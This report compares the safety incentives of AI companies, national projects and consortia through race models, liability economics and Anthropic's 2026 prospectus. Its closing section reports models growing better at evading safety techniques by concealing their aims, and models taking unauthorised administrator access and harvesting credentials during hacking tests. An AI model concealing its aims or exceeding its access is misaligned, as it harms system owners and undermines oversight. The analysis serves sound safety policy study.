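# Comparing the safety incentives of companies, governments and consortia at the AI frontier

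## What is being compared, and what would safe behaviour near the brink look like?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable artificial intelligence systems in existence at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Several American companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes that aim seriously enough to examine how rival states might react to it. A system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

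Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment methods are imperfect. Their flaws matter little while a developer can switch off a misbehaving system and try again, but they matter a great deal if the system is capable enough to resist. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

The brink is the period in which the next system might cause a loss of control or build its own successors largely unaided. It may arrive without a clear warning. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, there is no agreed point at which AI systems begin to improve themselves without human help, and the change will not be a single, sudden event like the first nuclear test in New Mexico. The people in charge will probably be reading ambiguous test results with rivals close behind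 them. Their decisions will depend partly on whom they answer to, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, found no consensus among researchers on which kind of organisation would do best.

### Companies, national projects and consortia

The lead-holder is the organisation that controls the most capable AI system and decides what to do with it. Few organisations can afford to build such a system. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run, the long computation that produces a model, cost $10 million to $100 million in 2024, and expected this to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend held. The computing cluster costs roughly ten times as much. These costs rule out universities and start-ups, leaving very large companies (and the AI developers they finance), national governments, and groups of states. Forethought's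 *AGI and World Government* (2026) names the same candidates.

A company answers to its board and its investors. In a national project, one government directs frontier development, even if a private firm employs all the engineers. The usual comparison is the wartime Manhattan Project. A consortium is a project that several states own and govern jointly, with or without companies as partners. Its advocates often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield doubts the comparison because particle accelerators have little military use and frontier AI has a lot, and proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and Western companies that would exclude China. Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a body open to every country. To a state left outside, such a consortium might look much like a national project backed by allies. Forethought's *What an international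 project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a design for one, but nobody has built it.

Many realistic arrangements fall between these types. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) distinguishes the ownership and control of a project from the rules that governments impose on it. A regulated company keeps its owners, but its host government can block a release or halt development until the company meets a safety standard. A government can have much tighter control over a company that works for it under contract. Lockheed Martin and Boeing have private shareholders, yet the US government is the main buyer of their weapons, places its own staff in their plants, controls which foreigners may see the technology, and can require them to fill its orders first. AI companies have taken a step in that direction. Patell and Guest note Pentagon awards, with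 a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Public-private partnerships mix the types further. Belfield models them on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft, the US government leads, and allies such as Britain, Canada and Norway contribute funding. An ally's contribution affects how much technology it receives and how early it gets its aircraft. The programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.

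Such hybrids are better classified by who can decide to train the next system, release it, or stop than by who owns them. The Cairo Review treats nationalisation similarly, as a matter of custody, release authority and final decision rights, with many degrees short of outright seizure. A contractor that can still refuse what officials ask is therefore a company lead-holder, while a firm that must train what they tell it to is part of a national project, even if it is nominally private.

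The test does not settle every real case. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because officials believed that someone had found a way round its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had apparently alerted them. The Cairo Review could not establish who had the authority to decide, and suspected that companies and agencies had improvised. Chinese developers are more closely tied to the state through licences, state computing resources and party channels, an arrangement The Cairo Review calls state steering. They still run their own research, so this report counts them as companies, though they have less room to refuse the state.

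American firms also hold their lead only as long as their government allows it. Forethought points out that a host government can watch a company and take it over by force if it grows too powerful. Milder measures would often be enough. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* describes emergency economic powers that the government can use, without a vote in Congress, to block transfers of money, equipment and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

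### Who leads in December 2026

A few American companies lead, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to fourteen. Later measurements mostly fall within that range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. It puts two recent Chinese models that anyone can download four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for such models through most of 2025.

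In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seemed to break the pattern. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported weaker results. K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. It achieved the most serious kind of software break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the American models did so on an average of 20. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the overall performance gap at about 3 percent in October. A few points on a benchmark can take months to make up, so that figure and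 a lag of several months may both be right.

The size of the lead affects how long whoever holds it feels able to wait. How long the lead lasts depends partly on why it is shrinking. A US official told Reuters that the main reason was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, every model the leaders release also helps their pursuers.

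As far as outsiders know, no government or consortium runs a frontier project. Bostrom said this in mid-2025, and a year later The Cairo Review reported that the leading American laboratories were still privately owned. A secret state project is possible but would be hard to hide, because frontier training needs enormous data centres and chips from a handful of suppliers. Researchers can therefore study directly how companies behave at the frontier, but evidence about governments and consortia has to come from other technologies and from how states have dealt with AI that others were building.

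### Slowing down, paying for alignment, letting outsiders in

Belfield calls a project safe if it does not deploy advanced AI until rigorous testing has shown the system to be safe and aligned. This definition is too narrow near the brink, because the danger could begin before deployment, while a developer is still training the system or using it in-house to write the next one. It also doesn't specify how outsiders could tell whether a project is safe. They can observe a developer's conduct, and the conduct most directly relevant to the risk is slowing down, investing in alignment, and accepting outside scrutiny.

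Slowing down means delaying the training, internal use or release of a more capable system because it might be dangerous. Delays also have other causes, such as late chips or an unfinished product, so a convincing case needs a system that the leading developer could have gone ahead with, and a rival close enough for the delay to threaten its lead. Which of these activities stops also matters. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release in 2026 and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. This made misuse by strangers less likely but did not in itself slow the next model, because a company can withhold a model from release while its engineers use it to build the successor.

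Spending on alignment is harder to interpret because much of it also improves the product, since customers will pay for a model that follows instructions. A large safety budget is therefore weaker evidence than the share of staff and computing power devoted to problems that customers won't pay to solve, such as whether a future system would hide its aims from the people testing it. The share is more informative than the total, which grows with the organisation anyway. A case in which alignment researchers found a problem and the lead-holder changed its plans would be even better evidence.

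Outside scrutiny is the examination of a lead-holder's systems and conduct by people it does not control. Its value depends on access. The British and American testers could run only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and their overall estimate rested on a single benchmark with a wide margin of error. They tested the closed American models with safeguards switched off to see the full extent of their abilities, which requires a developer's cooperation. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, could see still more, including how managers respond to a bad result.

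Access alone is not enough if examiners are not allowed to publish their findings, or if publishing them has no consequences. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day channel through which developers can show new models to the government before release. Because the testing is classified and confidentiality rules apply, officials may learn a good deal but the public will learn very little. The order also rejects any licensing requirement.

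### Why a costly act tells more than a promise

Any company, government or consortium that leads in AI has reasons to sound careful, whether or not it is. Diplomats face the same difficulty, because a promise carries no information if a bluffer would make it too. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) starts from the standard remedy, which is to look for acts that require enough sacrifice that a committed party would take them but an uncommitted one probably would not.

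Suppose a cautious act requires a sacrifice worth *c* and brings a benefit worth *r* in reputation, custom or political credit, and that both amounts are the same for whoever performs it. A careful frontrunner values the added safety at *H*, and a careless one values it at a smaller amount *L*. An observer can tell them apart by this act only if *L* + *r* < *c* ≤ *H* + *r*. If *r* is at least *c*, the careless frontrunner performs the act too, and the observer cannot tell how either would behave if the reward disappeared.

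Caution is still worth having when it is profitable, as when a company accepts testing because its customers insist on it. But near the brink, the gain from pressing on may far exceed anything customers can offer, so cases in which caution cost more than it brought in are a better guide to behaviour there.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals by when the cost is incurred and applies the scheme to both governments and AI companies. A public commitment to test a model ties the speaker's hands, and costs something only if the speaker breaks it. Money for testing facilities is a sunk cost. Continuing verification, for example of how data centres use their chips, is a cost in instalments. Work on more interpretable models, whose reasoning people can follow, is expensive at first but may recover some of the cost later. The value of a pledge thus depends on the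 penalty for breaking it, which differs a lot between a company that could lose customers and a state that keeps its programme secret.

Even an expensive act can be a misleading sign of how an organisation will behave later. Patell and Guest give two reasons for this when discussing how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, and both apply equally to safety. The first is that power can shift. A sum that looks huge today could be trivial to an organisation whose AI systems are driving enormous economic growth, and an organisation that behaves well under constraint may not do so once the constraint is gone. The second is that the people who decide, or what they want, can change. Companies replace chief executives and governments lose elections. A consortium is exposed to elections in several countries, although one new government may not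 be enough to change its course.

Arrangements that remove an option, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, therefore count for more than a record of good choices. An equivalent for safety would be an outside body that could in practice halt a training run, whatever the lead-holder's management wanted by then.

### Governing AI and leading it

Governments have dealt with AI almost entirely as regulators and customers of other people's projects. That record is a weak guide to how they would run their own, because a government gives up little when it restricts someone else's model. When officials restricted Fable 5, the disruption fell on Anthropic and its users. Had the model been the government's own, the same decision would have taken a tool away from its own agencies. Press reports in June said that one such agency, the National Security Agency, was using Anthropic's Mythos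 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

Officials in the same government can also want opposite things. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Months later, other officials were holding back an Anthropic model on security grounds. In a national project, officials who want the capability and officials who worry about it would answer to the same leadership, and those who worry would lose the independence that a regulator has from the firms it oversees.

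Some of the record does carry over. Staff who have spent years testing frontier models could bring that skill into a national project. Past laxity will probably carry over more reliably than past strictness. A government that ignores a danger when caution would demand little of it is unlikely to take more care when it must bear the burden itself, unless lobbying or a lack of legal powers had held it back.

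Outside scrutiny changes the most depending on who builds the model. CAISI is an outsider when it tests a model from Anthropic. If it tested a model built by the US government, it would be assessing its own employer's work. The outsiders would then have to be courts, legislators, independent scientists or foreigners, and secrecy rules could shut most of them out. Inspectors from one member of a consortium would be partly outsiders, since their government would own a share of the project without controlling it. Belfield ranks an allied project as the safest of the three, expecting that several decision-makers would make it safer. Whether any of them could send in an inspector over the others' objections would depend on a treaty that nobody has written yet.

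## When does a lead-holder of any kind choose to slow down?

Researchers have built several mathematical models of a race to powerful AI. These models represent a developer with only a few numbers, such as how far ahead it is and how much it minds losing, so the same equations can describe a company, a government or a consortium. The models help to work out which differences between the three ought to matter, but they are nearly worthless as forecasts because nobody knows the real values of the numbers.

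### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later authors usually treat as the starting point. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

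A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know how capable each of them is, and that the leader is ahead by *D* (Δ in the original paper). Once the leader has chosen its safety level *s*, the runner-up can stay behind or overtake. If it stays behind, the leader finishes first and the runner-up's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − *D*. Overtaking does not pay as long as

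*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader's own expected payoff from winning is *s*, so it wants as much safety as it can have without losing. It therefore chooses

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*).

If the leader tried to be more careful, the runner-up would take fewer precautions to get ahead, the leader would cut its own to regain the lead, and both would keep cutting. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety because each fears losing to one that cuts more. It stops at *D*/*e* because beyond that point the runner-up would rather let the leader win than take such a risk to win itself.

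The leader chooses less safety as enmity grows. In an illustrative case with a lead of 0.2, the leader can take 0.2 more safety than the runner-up and still draw level. If enmity is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.67, and the chance of disaster is about 33 percent. If enmity is 0.9, it chooses about 0.22, and the chance of disaster is about 78 percent. If the leader insisted on total safety when enmity was 0.9, the runner-up's expected payoff would be 0.1 from staying behind and nearly 0.8 from overtaking. Total safety is stable only when the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

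### What changes with the kind of lead-holder

A national project or a consortium could start with a larger *D* than any single company, because it could pool staff and computing power now split among rival firms. Merging also reduces the number of competitors. Armstrong and colleagues found that fewer teams meant less danger in most of the cases they examined, and suggested encouraging groups to merge.

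The paper gives every team the same enmity, *e*, but the derivation above uses only the runner-up's. The leader's safety therefore depends on how badly the second-place team wants to stop it from winning, and not on the leader's own enmity. A rival government might tolerate an American company winning and selling its product abroad, but be far more alarmed by an American military programme with the same lead. Or it might see no difference between them, given how much control the US government has over American firms.

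The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but a developer may bear only part of the harm. Limited liability, for instance, caps what a company's shareholders can lose. Suppose a disaster is worth *d* rather than 0 to the runner-up, because other people suffer much of the damage. The same steps then give *s* = min(1, *D*(1 − *d*)/*e*). With a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.3 and *d* of 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

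Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats shared harm more fully. Each of *N* labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to accumulate, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of them all. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) by at least

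*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. If a common rule set one pace for every lab, the hurdle would be only *r*. In Gan's illustrative calibration with three labs, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month for racing labs and 0.25 percent under the common rule.

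| Three labs in Gan's calibration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Each counts a third of the hazard it adds and competes for the prize | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds but still competes | 33% |
| Each counts a third of the hazard, but speed wins no prize | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace for all | 6% |

The 75 percent starting risk is an assumption borrowed from a published scenario, and Gan fitted *κ* so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the common rule still cuts the risk to about 4 percent, but the prize for speed then explains less than half of the gap on average. So making a lab answer for more of the harm helps a good deal in this model, though removing the prize helps more when the starting risk is 75 percent. Even the common rule includes only what the labs themselves could lose. A government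 or consortium that also counted its citizens' lives would have reason to go even slower.

What the teams know is the remaining difference, and here Armstrong and colleagues reached their most surprising result. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill and resources count for more than cutting corners. Putting illustrative values into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

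| What each team knows | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 82% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 73% |

Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows a rival is close can see that cutting corners could decide the race. But the right-hand column shows that more information does not always make things worse. When enmity is low and capability matters little, two teams that know each other's capability are safer than two that each know only their own. A lead-holder that publishes its test results could provoke different behaviour in its pursuers than one that works in secret, but whether publishing makes them safer depends on factors such as enmity and the importance of capability.

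### Two countries and a shared catastrophe

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, presents a simpler model. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which here stands for the expected harm from a risky AGI rather than for capability.

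Accelerating against a careful rival gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain exceeds the shared cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. If the gain is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 1.8, so a shared cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 produces a coordination game.

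However large the harm becomes, accelerating is still a country's best reply to a rival that accelerates, since the country will suffer the harm either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point in a different model, where the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's calculation and leaves only the fear that the other will get there first. In the RAND model, this result depends on the strong assumption that a second reckless country adds nothing to the danger created by the first, a simplification that Abraham and colleagues list among their limitations. In Gan's model every lab adds its own hazard, so a lab can reduce the total by slowing down even while the others race, though not by much. If one of the three labs slows to the common-rule pace, the others slow somewhat in response, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter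 of the reduction the common rule achieves.

A second version of the RAND model lets the race last for many rounds, with a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in any given one. While they wait, two careful countries each earn *C* per round from ordinary progress, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If each country keeps to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

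((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

With the numbers above and a shared cost of 1, the bracket comes to 0.8. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as careful progress yields at least 0.04 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the required difference rises to 0.8. Ordinary profits can therefore sustain a truce while AGI seems far off, but that truce can collapse once AGI seems close. The effect reverses when the shared cost exceeds the gain from racing, because the approach of AGI then gives both countries more reason to hold back. Whether they do depends heavily on whether the people in charge believe the danger is that large.

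### When cooperation lasts

Some heads of AI companies talk as if they were in a coordination game. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to a question about whether he would call for a pause if he could be sure that all his rivals would join it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Such answers don't commit their companies to anything. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same economists examine what would make a pause last.

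In that model, two firms can change their speed at any moment, between 0 and 1, and each can see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, but only if the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. A firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

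The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous racing is. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and two evenly matched firms cannot permanently keep to the pace of safety research. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping to that pace is stable and all-out racing is not. Between these cutoffs, either can last. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both because waiting for it then sacrifices less growth.

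In the model's cooperative outcome, the leader stops, lets the follower catch up, and then the two advance together at the pace of safety research. The leader does this only if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise, waiting would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger from existing systems, so the leader keeps racing, and cooperation can fail when it is most needed.

The gain from racing can also be very small. In one numerical example from the range where either outcome can last, a leader facing a rival determined to race earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit if it races too and 0.3396 if it slows down, a difference of about 1.5 percent. A profit-maximising firm would still race, but a modest penalty, or a board that gave some weight to the public's losses, would be enough to make it slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted harm to society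 would find it easier to keep to a safe pace.

Hidden progress makes cooperation harder. Suppose a firm's newest model stays inside the company for a time *L* before others learn of it. A firm that secretly races will have a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) by the time its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain restraint only if *L* is short enough. An embedded evaluator who reported on internal models would shorten *L*. When the danger is high enough, firms can sustain restraint however long *L* is.

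This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safest, but their race happens once, so knowing that a rival is close only makes cutting corners more tempting. In a continuing race, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the expectation of that response discourages cheating. The continuing race is more realistic, which favours openness about internal progress. But openness does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting until the other has stopped.

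In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) reaches a more hopeful result by adding something like a consortium. Members pool their research, submit to random audits and punish defectors, and the shared knowledge becomes more valuable as more of them contribute. Cooperation is stable if these gains are large enough, audits are affordable and punishments are severe enough. The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem that requires members to observe each other perfectly, although the model assumes that an audit catches a cheat only 80 percent of the time.

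### Does the size of the lead matter more than who holds it?

One could read the formula *D*/*e* to mean that it doesn't matter who holds the lead. On this view, any developer can be completely safe if its lead is long enough, but not if a rival is right behind it, however good its intentions. Policy should then aim to lengthen the lead of whoever is in front.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. It models two states that each choose to pause or race. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win. If the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas give the following thresholds for an even race and for one in which the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning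 when both states choose the same policy.

| How costly catastrophe must be before a state pauses | Even race | Frontrunner with a large lead | Laggard far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other state pauses | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| If the other state races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

A large lead makes a state much more willing to pause while its rival keeps racing. In an even race, the state would pause only if catastrophe were about nine times as bad as a safe win is good, but with a large lead that threshold falls to 1.4 times.

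But the same lead makes the laggard more reckless. In an even race it would join a pause once the cost reached 1.6, but when it is behind it keeps racing until the cost reaches 3.6. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. People seem to behave this way too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments and companies, but it suggests that the laggard's recklessness is not just an artefact of the model.

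In the formula, doubling the lead *D* has exactly the same effect as halving the enmity *e*. Who holds the lead affects both, so a policy that lengthens the lead by handing the project to a government could raise the rival's enmity enough to cancel the gain.

Pausing also uses up a lead. In Gan's calibration, a shared rule that can delay the finish by at most 12 months still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, because most of the benefit comes from waiting much longer. If that estimate were even roughly right, a pause that used the entire American lead over China, roughly seven months, would be too short.

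Most of these models also assume that a rival can catch up only through its own work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. In the first model, if theft halved a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety would also halve, from 0.22 to 0.11 in the hostile case. Complete and immediate copying would have the opposite effect. Gan shows that if every lab published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, racing would win no prize, and all would slow to the common-rule pace. Real copying is partial and takes time, so it can shrink the lead that allows caution while leaving enough of a prize to race for. How long a lead-holder can wait therefore depends partly on how well it guards its models.

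A leader with a perfectly secure lead can slow down, but it may choose not to. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader always uses its whole lead for safety because finishing sooner has no value in itself. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a monopolist keeps developing until the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. Competing firms go at least that far and often further. Removing competition prevents this excess, but the monopolist's stopping point still depends on what it stands to gain and whose losses it counts.

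Whether a lead-holder slows down also depends on how dangerous it believes the technology is. Most of these models assume that every player estimates the danger correctly, but real developers disagree widely about it. In the RAND example, a shared cost of 3 should make restraint possible, but a country that wrongly estimates it at 1 will accelerate, and its rival's best response is to accelerate too. A lead-holder is better protected against this mistake if its safety staff can get bad news to its leaders than if those leaders hear only from enthusiasts.

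The models also treat each developer as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point to contests within a country. For example, a governing party that needs to win the next presidential election may value a short-term success more than a pause that would serve the country. Companies have similar contests between research, sales and safety teams, and a consortium would also have disputes among its member governments. With a large lead, the winners of such a contest might slow down, or they might conclude that they can safely spend the time on something else.

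## What does market competition do to a company's safety decisions?

Much of the harm from an AI disaster would be an external cost, falling on people other than the company that took the risk. The usual legal remedy is to make the company pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to take care beforehand. This works badly if the damage could exceed the value of everything the company owns.

### How much the owners can lose

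*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) modelled people and firms that could not pay in full if a court held them liable. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such a firm may enter a business that is too dangerous to be worthwhile for society, and may spend too little on precautions. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage.

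Limited liability similarly caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares, because creditors can take a bankrupt company's assets but not its shareholders' homes or savings.

AI developers are rich, but the harm they might cause could be far larger than their wealth. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, a figure given by Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Take a company worth that much, and suppose that its next training run has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion in damage and bankrupting it. (Both numbers are invented.) Then

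society's expected loss = 1% × $50 trillion = $500 billion,

owners' expected loss = 1% × $1.4 trillion = $14 billion.

The owners bear less than 3 percent of the expected harm. A precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to $500 billion to everyone together, but the owners would gain only if it cost less than $14 billion.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. Suppose that every $5 billion spent halves whatever risk remains. The first $5 billion saves the owners $7 billion in expected losses, so they spend it. The next $5 billion would save them only $3.5 billion, so they stop, leaving a 1 in 200 chance of disaster. If they had to count all the damage, including harm to other people, they would spend $30 billion and cut the chance to 1 in 6,400.

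Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless, because full care then removes its liability instead of just making an accident less likely. In the example, a court would treat anything less than $30 billion of precautions as careless. The owners would still do better to spend $5 billion and accept an expected loss of $7 billion, for a total of $12 billion. Full care would become cheaper for them once the company was worth about $16 trillion, compared with about $32 trillion if it were liable however careful it had been.

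These sums leave out what the owners would suffer personally. An executive who believes that an AI system could kill everyone has a strong reason to be careful that isn't counted in the $14 billion. But the executive's own life is only one of billions at risk, and colleagues or shareholders who don't believe in the danger lack even that reason. Liability provides no incentive in the worst cases, because a court cannot award damages if the people who would sue are dead.

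Insurance could restore some of the missing incentive. An insurer that covered the whole $50 trillion at a fair price would charge $500 billion, or less if the company took better precautions. But the company would pay $500 billion to spare its owners an expected loss of $14 billion, so it would not buy the policy unless the law required it. Shavell found that insurance can make a firm more careless if insurers cannot check its precautions.

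Insurers may be unable to sell such a policy anyway. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its 2026 share offering that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The company's insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), and the damage in the example is more than 30,000 times that amount.

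A government could require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance before they do something dangerous. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such rules can improve decisions about risk but may also keep out poorer firms whose activities would be worthwhile. No AI company could meet a $50 trillion requirement. The government would have to forbid the training run or set a much lower figure, in which case the company still wouldn't have to pay for most of the harm.

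### The price of waiting

When a precaution takes time, its cost includes whatever the company loses to faster rivals. In the example, a delay that removed the whole risk would benefit the owners only if it lowered the company's value by less than 1 percent. Ordinary business news can lower it by more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow for the company, and that prediction markets marked its value down by about 4 percent.

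Being first matters so much because customers and investors pay for the best model. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best model (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also warned that added safety testing could affect its competitive position (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Mowshowitz has a starker interpretation of the prospectus, in which Anthropic is telling investors that it plans to have its models build better models and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

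The need for capital adds to the pressure to move quickly. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could default on other agreements and lose access to computing power. It could still afford a short delay, because by Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand, and a developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models. A long delay would be much riskier, because customers could leave for newer models while the bills stayed the same.

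Investors can also press for speed directly. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites the legal scholar Gad Weiss's concern that venture capitalists, who supply money in stages, can use the next instalment as leverage against safety work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to expect similar pressure from the stock market. In September he said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Private investors also want a return, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from them at the time.

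### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. American law requires a prospectus to list whatever could hurt the investment, and Anthropic's list filled 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

Much of the list is routine, but Anthropic also wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It said its models might improve too quickly for adequate safeguards to be put in place. The models already write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. Some models had become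 better at getting around safety techniques, for instance by concealing their aims, and Anthropic warned that this might reduce its ability to measure alignment.

Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

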